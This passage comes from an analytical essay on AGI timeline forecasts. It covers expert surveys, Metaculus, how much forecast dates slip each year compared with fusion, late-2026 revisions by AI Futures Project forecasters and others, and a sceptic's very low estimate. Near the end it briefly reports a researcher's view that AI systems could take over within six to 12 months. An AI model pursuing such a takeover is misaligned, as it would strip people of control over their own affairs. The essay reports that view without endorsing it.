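| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They put the chance that AGI arrives this century at about 80% and, if it does, the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 50% (80% × 50% = 40%). On the same condition, they put the chance by 2065 at 75%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because the median answers to separate questions need not come from the same people.

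Strictly speaking, the question was whether more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. Given how people argued over Astra, the panel could take years to agree even after someone had built AGI. The institute once reported answers to a similar question as if they were plain probabilities, and changed its report after critics objected.

Todd checked his own and other panellists' earlier forecasts against what happened and found that most were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but the score reached 94% by September. The superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too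 optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions about AI and judged only the one about the Olympiad medal correct. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But it deliberately follows the "loudest public predictions", and people who expect little to happen seldom make loud predictions. The panel is better evidence about forecasters in general, because everyone on it answers the same questions.

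Forecasters who misjudged how soon AI would pass certain tests have not necessarily misjudged when AGI will arrive. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Someone could have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that it will be slow to take over accountancy. The errors are a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but they don't show how much sooner.

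Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median one-year forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. However, many respondents seem to have been young people working in AI, and their short-term accuracy is only weak evidence that they are right about 2030.

### How fast the dates have moved

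Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, has the most frequently updated series. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts of this type went from about 50 years away to about five. If the first figure dates from soon after the question opened, that drop took about five years. As of July 2026, the forecast for the Metaculus question was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability starting in the late 2020s.

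These series can be compared with fusion by their slippage, the number of years a forecast date moves for each year that passes. For the American fusion programme, slippage was about 1.9 between 1976 and 1990.

| Series | Between | Date moved | Slippage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues, all tasks | 2016 and 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | −0.2 |
| All tasks | 2022 and 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | −13 |
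| All tasks | 2016 and 2023 | 2061 to 2047 | −2 |
| All jobs | 2016 and 2022 | 2136 to 2164 | 4.7 |
| All jobs | 2022 and 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | −48 |
| All jobs | 2016 and 2023 | 2136 to 2116 | −2.9 |
| Metaculus | December 2024 and February 2025 | January 2032 to April 2030 | about −10 |
| Metaculus | February and October 2025 | April 2030 to June 2033 | about 5 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 and July 2026 | June 2033 to November 2030 | about −3.5 |

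The −13 can't be a trend, though it is the most striking figure for anyone who thinks AGI is getting closer. At that rate, the all-tasks date would be 2034 after one more year and 2021, already in the past, after two. The surveys were also about 15 months apart, not 12, so the change was about −10 a year. ChatGPT came out between them, so the figure mostly reflects researchers' reaction to one surprise. The average of −2 a year over seven years is a better guide.

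The same researchers moved their dates for individual tasks much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. A little news can move the forecast for a distant event a long way, because a small change in the expected speed of progress makes a large difference over 40 years.

Over short periods, slippage depends heavily on the starting date. The Metaculus date moved about 14 months earlier between December 2024 and July 2026, a slippage of −0.7. Measured from February 2025 instead, the slippage is 0.4, which means the date moved later. The wait still shrank in both cases, because both numbers are below 1.

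A change in a question's wording can by itself make forecasts appear to slip. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a date no later than about 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, and three or four years later Grace's respondents gave 2061. Treated as one series, these dates slipped by about three or more years for each year that passed. But Müller and Bostrom asked when AI would do most professions as well as a typical person, while Grace asked when it would do every task better and more cheaply. The 17-year difference between Grace's two question formats does not explain her 13-year shift in this way, because she used both formats in both rounds. Even the later of the two dates from 2023 was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

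The choice of respondents has similar effects. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey at three conferences in which every forecast differed significantly by conference. People at a meeting on human-level AI gave the earliest dates. Grace's team expanded its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers. About 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level AI earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

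Several forecasts have moved later. The date for automating all jobs slipped by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, faster than fusion's did. Of the 18 tasks that Grace's team compared across all three rounds, 15 had later dates in the subsequent surveys than in 2016. Many of the best-known AI forecasters also moved their dates later in 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) followed people who had given at least two dates under similar definitions and found that only Todd had moved his earlier in 2025. From January to April 2026, everyone in this group who changed their date moved it earlier.

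A forecaster can reasonably predict the same wait year after year. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year should think it slightly more likely than not to arrive within seven years. If it has not arrived a year later and nothing else has changed, they should again expect it within seven years. Their date is now a year later, a slippage of 1, as in the fusion joke. If forecasters move their dates earlier while AGI still has not arrived, they must have learned something that makes it seem closer, or think they have.

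Forecasters who move their dates earlier may be wrong to do so. Simon's 1965 forecast gave 1985, and the one that Life attributed to Minsky in 1970 gave 1978 at the latest. The date moved seven years earlier in five years, a slippage of −1.4 years per year, yet no machine came close to meeting either forecast. Negative slippage shows that forecasters have become more optimistic, but whether they have good reason has to be judged from what the machines can do.

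### Forecasts in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in November. Legg had said in 2011 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. His date has hardly moved in 15 years, while the wait has shrunk from 17 years to about two, the opposite of the fusion pattern. Both men work for a company that sells AI, but very little AI was for sale when Legg made his original forecast.

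Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have revised their dates unusually often and in public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the year they considered most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. During 2025 they moved those dates further into the future. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

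The largest revision came in November, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in response, all its forecasters expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive probably in 2027. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and it depends on an uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Such an AI would not necessarily be an AGI, though it could help to build one.

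Others changed their minds at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

Some of those sceptics disagree with the optimists less than it seems. Gary Marcus's prediction that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027 is compatible with the Metaculus date of 2030. A much stronger claim appeared online in 2025, when one writer put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%. The writer defined AGI as a system that thinks and learns as people do, from about as few examples, and gave these reasons among others:

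- Language models need far more data than people do and cope badly with anything new.
- Tests favour tasks that software can grade automatically, which real work seldom allows.
- Most leading models scored nothing on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy.
- AI had done little for productivity.
- Earlier forecasts by AI's leaders had failed.

Some of these reasons are much weaker now. In November 2026, ARC Prize put GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-2 at 95.8%. In the discussion below the post, the sceptic agreed that coming up with new proofs after reading the mathematical literature would count as a language model having a novel idea. The sceptic's opponent offered to bet that this would happen within two years, and OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about seven months later.

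The point about data still holds, but it rules out AGI only if AGI must learn efficiently, as this sceptic and Joscha Bach require. The economic point also has some merit, since forecasters who expected no large effect on output by now were right.

But neither supports a probability as low as 0.1%. A forecaster who gives odds of a thousand to one has to be almost sure that today's methods will fail and that nobody will find better ones in seven years. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems by the end of 2027, and it did so more than a year early. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% if they answered in percentages and about one in 15 million if they used the form "1 in X".

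The sceptic does not appear to have published a new estimate since. Someone who started at 0.1% and then saw evidence ten times more likely if AGI is near than if it is not should now estimate about 1%. That would be far below the estimates of Metaculus or Legg, so the sceptic could update correctly and still disagree with nearly everyone else.
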